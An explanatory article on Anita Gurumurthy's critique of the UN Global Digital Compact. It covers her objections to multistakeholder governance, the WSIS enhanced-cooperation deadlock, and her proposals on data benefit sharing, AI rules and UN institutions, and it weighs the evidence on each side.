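# Anita Gurumurthy's critique of the UN Global Digital Compact

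## What was the Global Digital Compact, and what part did Anita Gurumurthy play in it?

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding United Nations agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and AI, but not military uses.

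Anita Gurumurthy is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, an Indian not-for-profit organisation that works on digital technology and global justice. Her Loughborough University biography, *Anita Gurumurthy*, also lists her as one of ten members of a group that supports the UN's work on technology for development. Between 2021 and 2024, she and her colleagues commented on the Compact at every stage. They objected mainly to multistakeholderism, the practice of having governments, companies, civil society and technical experts deliberate or decide together. Gurumurthy believes this practice gives large technology companies power over public rules.

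### What the World Summit settled and left open

The dispute is older than the Compact. Governments held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The Tunis Agenda, agreed at the second meeting, still sets the terms on which the UN discusses the internet. In it, governments accepted that states, companies and civil society each have their own role in governing the internet. They reserved authority over public policy for states, while companies were to keep an important role in the technical and economic side.

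Tunis led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and activists discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. It also produced a promise of "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments carry out their roles in international internet policy on an equal footing with one another. Supporters of multistakeholder governance have since used "equal footing" to describe all participants, including companies, and much of Gurumurthy's case depends on the difference.

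The IGF has met every year since 2006, but enhanced cooperation never got a comparable forum. Gurumurthy (2023) made this point to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN body that reviews follow-up to WSIS, in her input to its high-level panel on progress in implementing the summit's outcomes. She reminded delegates that the Tunis Agenda had treated the IGF and enhanced cooperation as "two distinct processes", and that the UN's Economic and Social Council was still urging work on enhanced cooperation in July 2022. By her account, the summit also dropped the question of who should oversee the technical management of the internet. The issues to be governed had since grown well beyond those under discussion in 2005, to include machine learning, algorithmic decisions and the platforms through which most people now reach the internet.

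### From proposal to adoption

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in September 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, a report that member states had requested at the UN's 75th anniversary the year before. According to the timeline in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, he proposed that the UN, governments, companies and civil society prepare the Compact in a "multi-stakeholder digital technology track" ahead of a Summit of the Future. In 2018, Guterres had set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Alibaba founder Jack Ma and the philanthropist Melinda Gates, a choice of chairs that Gurumurthy would later hold against the whole project. The panel reported in 2019, and Guterres issued a roadmap in 2020.

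In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators, the diplomats who run the talks and draft the text. They consulted states and other groups from January to June 2023 and held eight thematic sessions, or "deep dives", on subjects from connectivity to data protection and AI. Meanwhile, until 30 April, Guterres's technology envoy collected written submissions from anyone.

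Guterres then set out a fuller version of the plan in a May 2023 policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). About 2.7 billion people were still offline, and many developing countries risked becoming "mere providers of raw data" who would pay for services that their own data had helped to produce. The United States and China accounted for half of the world's largest class of data centres and almost 90 per cent of the market value of the biggest digital platforms. Guterres and Gurumurthy largely agreed on this diagnosis but differed on the remedy, since Guterres wanted multi-stakeholder cooperation in all three of the areas he called urgent: closing the digital divide, making the online world safe, and governing AI. He also suggested an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact, but governments relied on the IGF and the other WSIS meetings instead.

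Zambia replaced Rwanda as co-facilitator alongside Sweden in October 2023. The two countries' ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, published a list of possible elements in February 2024. They then published the first negotiating text, the Zero Draft, with a letter that the United Nations (2024) circulated on 1 April. States gave the draft a first reading on 2 and 3 May. On 15 May, the co-facilitators issued the first revision, Rev 1, with a letter reporting that many delegations thought the Zero Draft a solid basis for negotiation (United Nations, 2024). In June, they scheduled a second revision and hoped for consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's July meeting on development goals.

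They issued Rev 3 on 11 July under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. The fourth and fifth objectives had changed since the Zero Draft. Digital Watch summarised the Zero Draft's fourth objective as equitable international data governance and its fifth as covering emerging technologies, including AI. In the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the fourth was "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches", without the word "international", and the fifth covered only AI. Both changes remained in the adopted text.

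According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, more than ten states broke silence (formally objected to a draft) in the months before the summit, and states clashed over subjects including cross-border data flows and military uses of technology. The foundation, a German liberal political organisation, identified the adopted text as the fourth revision and found its language on human rights vaguer than that of the Zero Draft.

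On the day of adoption, Russia submitted an amendment aimed at the Pact as a whole rather than its digital annex, co-sponsored by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. It would have added a paragraph barring the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved to take no action on the amendment, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, by consensus. China, which had abstained on the motion, welcomed the Compact the next day.

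### What governments agreed

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* has thirteen principles and five objectives. Under each objective governments made commitments, many with a deadline of 2030 and nearly all with a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for that year. In short form the objectives are:

1. to close digital divides and speed up progress on the development goals;
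2. to widen inclusion in the digital economy and share its benefits;
3. to make the digital space open, safe and respectful of human rights;
4. to advance data governance that is responsible, equitable and interoperable, meaning that different countries' rules can work together;
5. to strengthen the international governance of AI.

In most of the commitments, states promise to act at home or encourage action by others. In three, they request or promise a new body or process at the UN. Governments asked the CSTD to set up a working group on data governance, open to all stakeholders, and encouraged it to report to the General Assembly no later than the session that opened in September 2026. Its possible subjects include basic principles, data flows between countries and ways of sharing the benefits of data. Governments also committed to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with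 balanced geographic representation, to assess the technology's effects, risks and opportunities, and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others would talk on the margins of existing UN conferences. The Compact left the terms of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiation among states.

The Compact includes something for each side of the WSIS dispute. It says internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature", with the IGF as the primary platform for discussing it. It also says stakeholders act in accordance with their "respective roles and responsibilities", and governments reaffirmed the Tunis provisions, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The Compact adds no timetable or institution for enhanced cooperation. It invites the twenty-year review of the summit, WSIS+20, to work out in 2025 how existing forums could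 help carry out the Compact. Companies and civil society groups may endorse the Compact voluntarily, but neither their endorsement nor the Compact itself creates a legal duty.

### Gurumurthy's part

Gurumurthy took part as a civil society advocate, with no seat in the negotiations, and she seldom worked alone. Her most frequent co-author is Nandini Chami, IT for Change's deputy director. Other texts came from IT for Change as a whole or from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition for which it acts as secretariat. These collective texts reflect a position she shares and helped to shape, but they are not her personal statements, and colleagues delivered several of them.

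The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* lists the coalition's fifteen members: IT for Change, Oxfam International, Public Services International, DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), the Transnational Institute, Third World Network, Social Watch, Just Net Coalition, Global Policy Forum, ETC Group, SOMO (the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations), GRESEA, ALAI (the Latin American Information Agency), Equidad and Campaign of Campaigns. They include trade unions, feminist groups and development charities as well as specialists in digital rights. The members worked on the submission for several months and consulted communities in the Global South. Six other organisations, most of them Latin American, validated it.

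The coalition also brought the argument to the IGF. On 8 October 2023, the day before the main programme of that year's meeting in Kyoto, it held a three-hour session with two of the IGF's standing groups. Gurumurthy opened the session and moderated it in person, and Chami was among the speakers. The IGF's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) reports on three rounds, "Build it", "Break it" and "Fix it". In the first, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, defended the plan as a framework that governments would negotiate but companies and civil society could help to form. Chami replied in the second that the aspirations of WSIS had been forgotten in the process and rights over data reduced to privacy. Helani Galpaya of LIRNEasia, a research organisation, said the UN system had failed to hold its own members to account for draconian digital laws, which is a difficulty for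 anyone who wants governments to lead. Galpaya also doubted that poorer governments, short of money for basic needs, could give the negotiations much attention.

In date order, the main interventions by Gurumurthy and her colleagues were these:

- 19 January 2022: Gurumurthy responded to the proposal in "Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-democratic Abyss", an article in the online magazine Bot Populi. The publications list in IT for Change's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) confirms the date and names her as sole author. The same report mentions a video statement by the organisation at a General Assembly consultation on *Our Common Agenda*, without naming the speaker.
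- March 2023: IT for Change and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published a charter of feminist demands for the Compact. IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* (2023) has it twice, once under Gurumurthy, Chami and A. Sharma and once under Gurumurthy and Chami only.
- 27 March 2023: Viraj Desai spoke for IT for Change at the "deep dive" on digital inclusion and connectivity, as the organisation noted in IT for Change's *Consultation on Global Digital Compact*. It took part in another consultation on 8 May.
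- 29 March 2023: Gurumurthy gave her statement to the CSTD, speaking on behalf of many civil society organisations from the Global South and drawing on colleagues' research.
- 2023: the Global Digital Justice Forum sent in its collective submission, which rejected "equal footing" for companies.
- 8 October 2023: Gurumurthy moderated the session in Kyoto.
- February 2024: Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of IT for Change addressed the co-facilitators for the organisation and the coalition. The text is Ashraf (2024), in *Global Digital Justice Forum's and IT for Change's Statement to the Co-Facilitators*.
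- 8 March 2024: IT for Change, again for the coalition, sent comments on the list of possible elements, under the title IT for Change's *Written Input to the Structural Elements of the Global Digital Compact* (2024).
- 29 April 2024: Gurumurthy, Chami, Shreeja Sen and Ashraf published "The Global Digital Compact We Need for People and the Planet", four weeks after the Zero Draft. It appears on her author page, Bot Populi's *Anita Gurumurthy*.
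- 29 May 2024: Gurumurthy spoke at a WSIS+20 roundtable on multistakeholder cooperation within the UN. The coalition made a separate statement to the organisers of the event.
- Summer 2024: Ashraf gave IT for Change's input on Rev 3, an authorship recorded in IT for Change's *Internet Governance publications*.
- 28 August 2024: Gurumurthy and Chami published "Global Digital Compact: Back-sliding to a Failed Free-market Playbook?", less than a month before the summit.
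- September 2024: a report by several Southern authors, timed for the summit, included a chapter by Gurumurthy, Chami and Amay Korjan. On 24 September, two days after the adoption, Gurumurthy spoke in New York at an experts' meeting of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, as noted in IT for Change's *Anita Gurumurthy*.
- 14 October 2024: Gurumurthy and Chami turned to the adopted text in Bot Populi, with an article called "The Global Digital Compact is Here: What Now for Civil Society?"

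## Why does she say that multistakeholder governance favours large technology companies?

Gurumurthy's objection begins with the grounds for taking part. In a democracy, people have a say in making a rule because they will have to live under it, whereas in a multistakeholder process they have one because they hold a "stake", a professional, technical or financial interest in the matter. In January 2022, responding to *Our Common Agenda* in Bot Populi, Gurumurthy called this a "post-democratic" notion of participation. On this basis, a company whose revenue depends on a rule has at least as good a claim to shape it as the people who must obey it. She quoted the scholar and activist Michael Gurstein, who remarked that such decisions come from the governed only in the "trivial sense" that stakeholder groups also consist of people.

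Participants in multistakeholder governance meet as formal equals with the same right to speak, but a large platform company has more money, staff and data than most civil society groups and many governments. Gurumurthy argues that talk of equal footing hides this imbalance. In *The Great Takeover*, a study for a coalition of campaign groups, Manahan and Kumar (2021) add that the word "stakeholder" blurs different kinds of responsibility. Governments have a duty to the people who elected them, companies answer to their shareholders, and communities whose rights are at risk have their own claim to be heard.

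Gurumurthy and Chami found that the Compact lacks the rules a parliament has on who represents whom and what happens when interests conflict. Their August 2024 article in Bot Populi describes its approach as "laissez-faire" because it assumes that open discussion among states, companies and others will produce a consensus in the public interest. They wanted a fixed and accountable procedure for weighing competing interests. Without one, they believe, the participants with the most resources decide which problems get attention. Nobody can bind a company that disagrees, so the process ends in principles and pledges.

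The lack of international rules also lets powerful countries choose whichever forum suits them. Gurumurthy and Chami's example is the United States, which treated data governance as a trade matter for years before it changed course in late 2023. In *Towards a Global Digital Constitutionalism*, published in the journal *Development* in June 2021, they had similarly argued that rule-making was moving to small groups of states and to technical standards bodies led by companies. They wanted the UN to stop tolerating corporate rule-making, as it had in the past, and build a "transformative global constitutionalism".

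Anyone can check a forum's statutes to see whether it has rules on representation. The claim that companies benefit from the lack of such rules is causal, so supporting it requires cases in which their involvement changed the result.

### The deadlock over enhanced cooperation

Two UN working groups, in 2013–14 and 2016–18, tried to work out what enhanced cooperation should involve, but neither could agree on recommendations. In *Global Digital Compact – linchpin for a future multilateralism?*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2023) blamed the United States and "its Big Tech lobbies" for scuttling the effort, but did not describe how the lobbies did it. They were more careful in Bot Populi in August 2024, where they attributed to "some commentators" the view that the existing arrangements had always suited American strategic interests.

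The Brazilian diplomat Benedicto Fonseca Filho chaired the second group and described its work in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018). The group had 22 member states and 20 other members from companies, civil society, the technical and academic communities and international organisations. It held five meetings and received 37 written contributions, but its members could not agree on whether enhanced cooperation needed a new institution, or even on the nature and scope of the process. The General Assembly had already noted "the divergent views held by Member States" when it asked for the group in 2015.

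Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, explained the failure as a bargaining problem between two camps. In *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues*, Hill (2018) wrote that one camp was content with small improvements to existing arrangements, while the other believed those arrangements had failed. Both preferred having no report, because the first did not want new bodies mentioned and the second thought that omitting them would have implied that none were needed.

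Hill is critical of the status quo. He belongs to the Just Net Coalition, a member of the Global Digital Justice Forum, and he later reviewed the August 2024 article before publication. He also accused the United States and its allies of inconsistency for resisting new bodies at the UN while taking spam and data flows to the World Trade Organization, where talks are far less open. Yet even he did not attribute the deadlock to corporate lobbying. Disagreement among states is enough to explain it. Companies gained because the outcome left them with no new international rules to follow, but neither account shows that they caused the deadlock.

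### A panel, a pledge and a vaccine scheme

Corporate presence was plainer in the High-level Panel, which Jack Ma and Melinda Gates chaired. In Bot Populi, Gurumurthy took Guterres's reliance on the panel's work as a sign of how much influence Big Tech has over policy. But the panel's conclusions are weak evidence that Ma and Gates steered it towards the interests of technology companies. In August 2024 Gurumurthy and Chami cited its report to support their own position, reading it as a call for stronger multilateralism, complemented by multistakeholder participation. The panel had also concluded that no single mix of the two would suit every digital issue. *A Responsible Internet to Increase Trust in the Digital World* describes one of the panel's three models as an "IGF Plus" that would bring in more representatives and produce results that people could act on. Another, a "digital commons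 architecture", had linked tracks for governments and for wider groups.

The Christchurch Call of 2019 is a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online. It followed the livestreaming of an attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Gurumurthy and Chami cite it as proof that multistakeholder methods do not work against hate and extreme speech, but they give only one reference and no figures. Even if they are right, a pledge can fail without companies having captured it. Manahan and Kumar describe cybersecurity and terrorism as an agenda pushed by states, including New Zealand and France. The Call does fit Gurumurthy's view that multistakeholder processes end in voluntary rules, but to show that the format is at fault, she would need to compare the Call with binding law on the same kind of content.

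Gurumurthy and Chami mention COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing Covid-19 vaccines, only in the conclusion of their August 2024 article. They say that relying on it undermined universal healthcare and reinforced the patent rules that kept vaccines scarce, but they give no data or source for this. Governments agreed the main international patent rules at the World Trade Organization, so multilateral decisions share some of the blame.

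A better example of companies setting the agenda is the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which began in 2013 with Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and the US aid agency among its members. It drew up "guiding principles" for poorer countries to adopt as policy, so the companies helped write the advice that governments received. According to Manahan and Kumar, Gurstein objected that the principles assumed market solutions from the start, and that any research carried out under them would therefore tend to confirm them. But Gurstein was a committed critic, and his objection does not establish what governments did with the advice.

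### Counting the participants

Gurumurthy and Chami also rely on Manahan and Kumar for the claim that more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives have grown up in digital policy, under the domination of powerful countries and large companies. The study lists exactly 21, out of 103 across five fields. Seven deal with cybersecurity and terrorism. Microsoft sits on the governing bodies of nine and Facebook on those of eight. Manahan and Kumar identified 164 influential participants in the 21 initiatives, and business was the largest group:

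| Group | Share of influential participants |
|---|---|
| Business and industry | 28% |
| Academic and research institutions | 20% |
| International non-governmental organisations | 15% |
| UN and other intergovernmental bodies | 10% |
| Northern governments and donors | 7% |

These figures measure companies' presence, which may not reflect their influence. Northern governments and donors made up almost a quarter of the 73 funders, companies 16 per cent and corporate philanthropies 15 per cent, but the study does not add up what they gave. The initiatives' omissions are better evidence that companies controlled the agenda. Manahan and Kumar found no initiative devoted to mass disinformation or to companies' exclusive use of the data they collect. However, governments could have started one and did not.

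Manahan and Kumar say openly that they took the growing dominance of companies as a working hypothesis, wanted their research to serve political action, and did not actively seek out people who worked inside the initiatives. They also thank Gurumurthy and her colleague Parminder Singh for "extensive help" with the internet chapter, and IT for Change belongs to the coalition that published the study, so Gurumurthy is partly citing her own circle when she cites it.

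The written consultation on the Compact gives a different picture, because few of the submissions came from companies. The DNS Research Federation's *What to look out for in the Zero-Draft of the Global Digital* (2024) sorted 177 submissions by type of sender. Civil society and academia sent 44.63 per cent, governments and intergovernmental organisations 20.90 per cent, and companies 8.47 per cent. Multistakeholder bodies, such as national versions of the IGF, accounted for most of a further 18.64 per cent. However, a large company has other ways to reach a government.

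The same figures support Gurumurthy's point about inequality between regions. Of the submissions tied to a region or country, 40.6 per cent came from the Global South, where the great majority of the world's people live. *The Global Digital Compact* (Komaitis, 2024) found that most company submissions came from North America and none from Africa or South America. No African government sent its own submission, though some belonged to groups of states that did.

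Konstantinos Komaitis, a researcher on internet governance, concluded that respondents were strongly committed to the multistakeholder model. His figures show weaker support than that suggests. Fifty-one submissions, fewer than a third, used the word "multistakeholder", and those that made it their framework came mainly from Europe, North America and the Caribbean. The organisation that runs Australia's .au domain, a self-described supporter of multistakeholder governance, paid for both analyses. Neither side has evidence on this question from a disinterested party. A wider research review, *Multistakeholderism* (2019), found that scholars still needed to do more research on who gains and who loses from such arrangements.

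### The Digital Cooperation Forum and the ILO

Gurumurthy criticised a specific proposal by Guterres, the Digital Cooperation Forum, in which states, companies and civil society would take part. In his policy brief, he cited the precedent of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers set labour standards together.

With four colleagues from IT for Change, Gurumurthy replied in Bot Populi that the comparison left out what makes the ILO work. In their account, only member states can nominate the representatives of workers and employers, and conduct can be measured against a body of labour rights built up over decades. This makes it clear whom each representative speaks for and what duties each party has. The proposed Forum had no rule on nominations and no agreed set of rights and duties. Guterres suggested that small businesses and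 start-ups might take part through representative bodies, but Gurumurthy and her colleagues doubted that this would offset the power of large corporations to set the agenda. They also asked whether the Forum was meant to be the missing mechanism for enhanced cooperation. If so, they could not see how it would protect the right of states to make public policy.

This is the most precise version of her argument because she names a working alternative, but the ILO's model would be hard to copy. Its constitution requires governments to agree their nominees with the most representative organisations of employers and workers, where these exist. Most digital rights groups, unlike trade unions, do not have members who elect their leaders, and nobody has settled which groups could speak for a platform's users or the people whose data it holds. Letting governments nominate representatives would also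 give them a way to keep critics out.

Komaitis opposed the Forum for a different reason, reporting that it had no support in the wider internet community, which wanted to keep the IGF and avoid duplicates. Twenty-six consultation submissions mentioned the IGF in this way, but the consultation closed in April, before Guterres published his plan, so they are better evidence of a general dislike of new forums than of opposition to this one. Gurumurthy opposed the same proposal as the IGF's defenders, but her objection was that it would repeat the IGF's weaknesses, not that it might displace the IGF.

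### What she would put in its place

Gurumurthy wants governments to make the decisions openly, with a permanent structure through which "people's constituencies" can help set the agenda. She and Chami explained this most fully in their 2023 article. Under their proposal, the Compact would be a first step, after which the UN would begin work on a treaty on digital human rights. The treaty would protect individuals and communities from "state excess" as well as "corporate impunity", and would include a right to development.

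They also proposed a new specialised agency for frontier technologies and sustainability sciences, modelled on the ITU. It would run programmes and coordinate the UN bodies that now deal with digital questions separately.

Gurumurthy and Chami also want control of internet names and addresses to be truly international. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates them, and in 2014 the United States began to hand its oversight of this work to an international multistakeholder community. But ICANN is still a US corporation, and Gurumurthy and Chami argue that the American government could therefore interfere with it. They suggest that the ITU or a new UN body might oversee it instead.

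She does not want to abolish multistakeholder discussion. The August 2024 article asks governments to strengthen the IGF with dedicated funding and better representation of developing countries. It accepts that the arrangements that give technical internet bodies legitimacy may work for them, but argues that these cannot be copied into every area of policy and that each issue needs its own rules on who counts as a stakeholder. In a submission on the draft Pact for the Future, IT for Change similarly asked for a clear separation between the roles and powers of states and those of other participants.

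### The defence of multistakeholder governance

Defenders of multistakeholder governance argue first that engineers, companies, academics and users built and ran the internet without waiting for a treaty, and that it connected billions of people. Komaitis found that technical experts wanted the bodies that manage addresses and open standards to stay independent of top-down policy from governments or anyone else. Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact — Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) asked negotiators to keep the draft's strong references to the multistakeholder model. The organisation, which promotes an open internet, favoured language that described a single, decentralised network outside top-down control. On this view, Gurumurthy's plan for ICANN would remove the possibility of American interference, but nearly two hundred governments would then be certain to bargain politically over it.

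Human rights groups support the model for a different reason. It lets them take part in discussions, whereas an intergovernmental negotiation may exclude them. In ARTICLE 19's *Call for Inputs* (2025), ten organisations said that one of the main achievements of WSIS was to demonstrate how multistakeholder governance works. They included the Association for Progressive Communications and the Wikimedia Foundation, but also Data Privacy Brasil, Derechos Digitales, Paradigm Initiative and Research ICT Africa. The model therefore has support beyond large companies and Northern governments.

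These groups have reason to worry about states. Governments censor, shut down networks and spy on their critics, and Galpaya had raised the issue of their draconian laws at Kyoto. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global digital governance after the UN Summit of the Future* warned that centralising digital governance at the UN could empower governments and undermine human rights. Although companies that help make the rules may bend them in their favour, a government that controls the process can exclude the people the rules are supposed to protect.

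Gurumurthy's point about resources also supports a practical objection to her own argument. The DNS Research Federation argued that overlapping processes use up the attention of countries that have little to spare. A new agency and a treaty negotiation would take years of meetings. Rich states could staff all of them, and large companies could lobby at each stage.

Some supporters of civil society participation share much of her diagnosis. *WSIS+20*, a 2024 special edition of the civil society yearbook Global Information Society Watch, covered "the failing multistakeholder system and how it can be revived". *Aligning rhetoric with reality* reports similarly mixed views from interviews with people inside multistakeholder initiatives on food. Most saw a wide gap between the ideals of these processes and their own experience. Many held states and international organisations responsible for fair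 governance, yet many also saw "no other option".

Gurumurthy's alternative addresses part of this argument. A treaty that restrained states as well as companies would be a better safeguard than simply transferring power to governments, and her structure for people's constituencies would give civil society a formal place. But she has not said who would choose its members or what they could do if governments ignored them, though she put the same questions to the Digital Cooperation Forum.

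Leaving decisions to states would not keep companies out either. In their 2023 response in Bot Populi, she and her colleagues described the existing multilateral system as "held to ransom by powerful nation-states and their corporations". The same governments that could not agree on the purpose of enhanced cooperation would have to write the treaty. The United States, home to most of the companies she wants to restrain, could decline to join it.

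## What did she want the Compact to do about data, AI and public finance?

Gurumurthy wanted international rules to change who profits from digital technology. She shared Guterres's worry that poorer countries would supply raw data and then buy the services built on it. In her view, connecting more people and letting data move more freely would only increase this trade unless governments changed its terms first. She called for countries and communities to have a claim on their data, for common rules to bind AI developers, and for public money to pay for digital infrastructure. In March 2024, IT for Change also asked the co-facilitators to set out the current position on each issue, to give governments a baseline for planning changes.

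### How concentrated is the digital economy?

Like Guterres before her, Gurumurthy took as her baseline that American and Chinese companies accounted for about 90 per cent of the big platforms' market value. She and three co-authors repeated the figure in their April 2024 article on the Zero Draft. The South Centre (2024), a research organisation of developing countries, also published the article. They cited a 2021 UNCTAD report, but Dawn's *Digital wealth concentrates in US, China* (2019) had already given the same share from UNCTAD's 2019 report, which covered the 70 largest platforms.

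More recent figures suggest that the biggest companies have pulled further ahead. According to UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk*, the five largest digital multinationals' combined share of sales rose from 21 per cent in 2017 to 48 per cent in 2025. In March 2026, US companies made up 75 per cent of the market value in PwC's *Global Top 100 companies by market capitalisation* (2026), though that list covers every industry.

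Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Using data on chip purchases, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips, which could make up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's central estimate. Poorer countries have very little computing power. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that high-income countries held 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's top 500 high-performance computing systems in June 2025.

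Gurumurthy was therefore right about concentration, but pairing the two countries understates the American lead in AI.

### Common formats and common rules

Data is technically interoperable when different systems can read it because they use the same formats and protocols, as when two hospitals in different countries store test results in the same way. Interoperable governance concerns the rules on whether each country lets its hospital send results abroad, who may use them there, and what patients can do if someone misuses them. In Bot Populi in August 2024, Gurumurthy and Chami accepted that common formats are necessary, but they thought the Compact's drafters were treating the rules as a technical matter too.

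In Rev 4, the co-facilitators had proposed "interoperable" mechanisms that would let data "flow with trust" within and between countries. Gurumurthy and Chami objected that talks on such mechanisms mostly concern safeguards for personal data. Those safeguards could protect people's privacy and still leave their country with no say in who profits from their data. If the country reserved farm data for local start-ups, for example, or charged foreign companies for access, its trading partners could object that it was restricting the flow of data. Gurumurthy and Chami wanted each government to decide, sector by sector, which flows serve its interests. They noted that even the G20 countries define sensitive data differently, and that African countries may stifle home-grown approaches if they copy the European Union's data protection law.

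This reads a lot into the word "interoperable". Countries can make their rules work together without making them identical, and the clause in Rev 4 also called for respect for "applicable legal frameworks". In 2023, the Global Digital Justice Forum had itself asked for binding international standards on interoperability and personal data protection, and for governments to bring their privacy laws into line with a Council of Europe convention. The coalition thus accepted common rules on privacy, even European ones, but objected to rules that protect privacy while letting companies keep the profits.

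In the 2023 United Nations policy brief, Guterres made the opposite case, for pooling data. He compared digital technologies to air and water, whose potential depends on shared access. He noted that nobody could measure worldwide progress on 41 per cent of the 92 environmental indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals, because the data were not interoperable and countries did not report in a standard way. Governments that insisted on national control could make such gaps worse. They could also use that control to spy on their citizens, and Guterres counted "data-fuelled State surveillance" among the serious risks to human rights.

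Gurumurthy and four colleagues replied in Bot Populi that global data pools were a legitimate aim, but that rules on sharing the benefits had to come first. Otherwise, they argued, companies would take over pools that developing countries had helped to build, as researchers and activists had already seen in health and food. On surveillance, the Forum asked for a right to encryption and opposed the general scanning of private messages on people's devices. It also wanted to keep the regulators who protect personal data separate from the bodies that manage shared data. These safeguards would restrain a government that adopted them, but it could instead claim sovereignty over data and ignore the other proposals.

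### Sharing the benefits of data

Gurumurthy does not think opening data to everyone would solve the problem either. In their 2023 article, she and Chami argued that a company can process open data and use intellectual property law to keep the results to itself. The companies with the most computing power would gain the most. Gurumurthy and Chami instead proposed access and benefit sharing, in which those who use a shared resource, here data, must meet conditions for access, and the communities that supplied it receive benefits in money or another form.

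They took the idea from the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The protocol recognises each country's right to control access to its genetic resources, such as plants and microbes, and to receive a fair share of what others gain from them. In August 2024, Gurumurthy and Chami used the example of genetic sequence databases to show how digital copies can get round these rules:

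1. A researcher reads the genetic code of a plant or microbe from one country and deposits the sequence in a database of the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration. The databases accept it without checking the depositor's background.
2. Anyone can download the sequence, free of charge and anonymously.
3. A drug company uses the sequence to develop a product, with no need for a physical sample, and patents the result.
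4. The country of origin does not know who used the sequence, so it has nobody to ask for a share.

The databases' open policy is older than the Convention and was originally meant to help science. Gurumurthy and Chami adapted the example from an article by Nithin Ramakrishnan for Third World Network, another member of the Forum. They did not name a patent or estimate what any country had lost, so the example shows how a loss could happen but not how often. They also did not weigh what researchers in poorer countries gain from free access.

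In Cali in November 2024, the parties to the Convention tried to remedy the problem for sequence data by agreeing on a fund that companies profiting from the data are asked to pay into. The suggested payment of 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue is voluntary, but the formula avoids having to price each sequence. Gurumurthy and Chami's broader proposal has no such formula. They acknowledged that the world has no accepted framework for valuing data, and blamed this for poorer countries' inability to claim a fair share, but did not suggest a framework themselves. A single record is usually worth almost nothing until someone combines it with millions of others, which makes it hard to decide how much each supplier deserves.

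They also left open who would speak for a community. Data about a farmer's land might concern a village, a cooperative, an Indigenous people and a nation at once. In the South Centre article, Gurumurthy and her colleagues criticised the Zero Draft for overlooking how "overlapping data communities" would make decisions, but did not say how they should. If governments spoke for everyone, the money might not reach local communities.

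The Global Digital Justice Forum found a smaller example. Under a Māori licence, developers who use language data that a community helped create must make the resulting products available to that community and return them to the common pool. This can work where a recognisable group controls a dataset, but it is much harder to apply to the data that a global platform collects from people who have never met.

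### Rules for AI

The Forum wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle to AI research as well as to its use. This principle, which comes from environmental law, lets regulators act against a serious risk before scientists are certain about it. The Forum would have required risk assessments before and after deployment, covering threats to human rights, peace and security from each specific use, and would have banned some uses. Governments, especially in developing countries, would also refuse market access to foreign AI companies that did not comply with rules on transparency and accountability. Countries with small markets would have less leverage than those with large ones, and might lose the service.

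Guterres had suggested a high-level advisory body on AI. Gurumurthy and her colleagues answered in Bot Populi that advice would not be enough, because large companies' models operate across borders and no international rules constrain them. The Forum had already asked for binding common standards on how developers design, build and use AI. It also wanted binding regulation of lethal autonomous weapons and a worldwide ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The Compact left out military uses, so it was the wrong place for these last two demands.

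The Forum also urged governments to reject rules in some trade agreements that stop them from requiring foreign companies to hand over source code. Companies want to protect their code from copying, but the rules make transparency harder to enforce. A regulator would need more than source code to understand an AI model, however, because the model's behaviour also depends on its training data and learned parameters.

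The Forum also complained that an "unhelpful long-termism" guided the mapping of AI risks. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and in AI policy people often link the term with the fear that advanced systems could destroy humanity. The Forum thought this outlook had encouraged much talk about "ethical AI", which could not deal with the harm AI was already doing by concentrating power and entrenching inequality.

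Guterres gave existential risk from AI more attention than the Forum did. In the policy brief, he asked states to consider a fund for research and preparedness on such risks. In June 2023 he told reporters that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and said, "We must take those warnings seriously" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). But he was also worried about misinformation, surveillance and the future of work, so he and the Forum differed mainly in emphasis.

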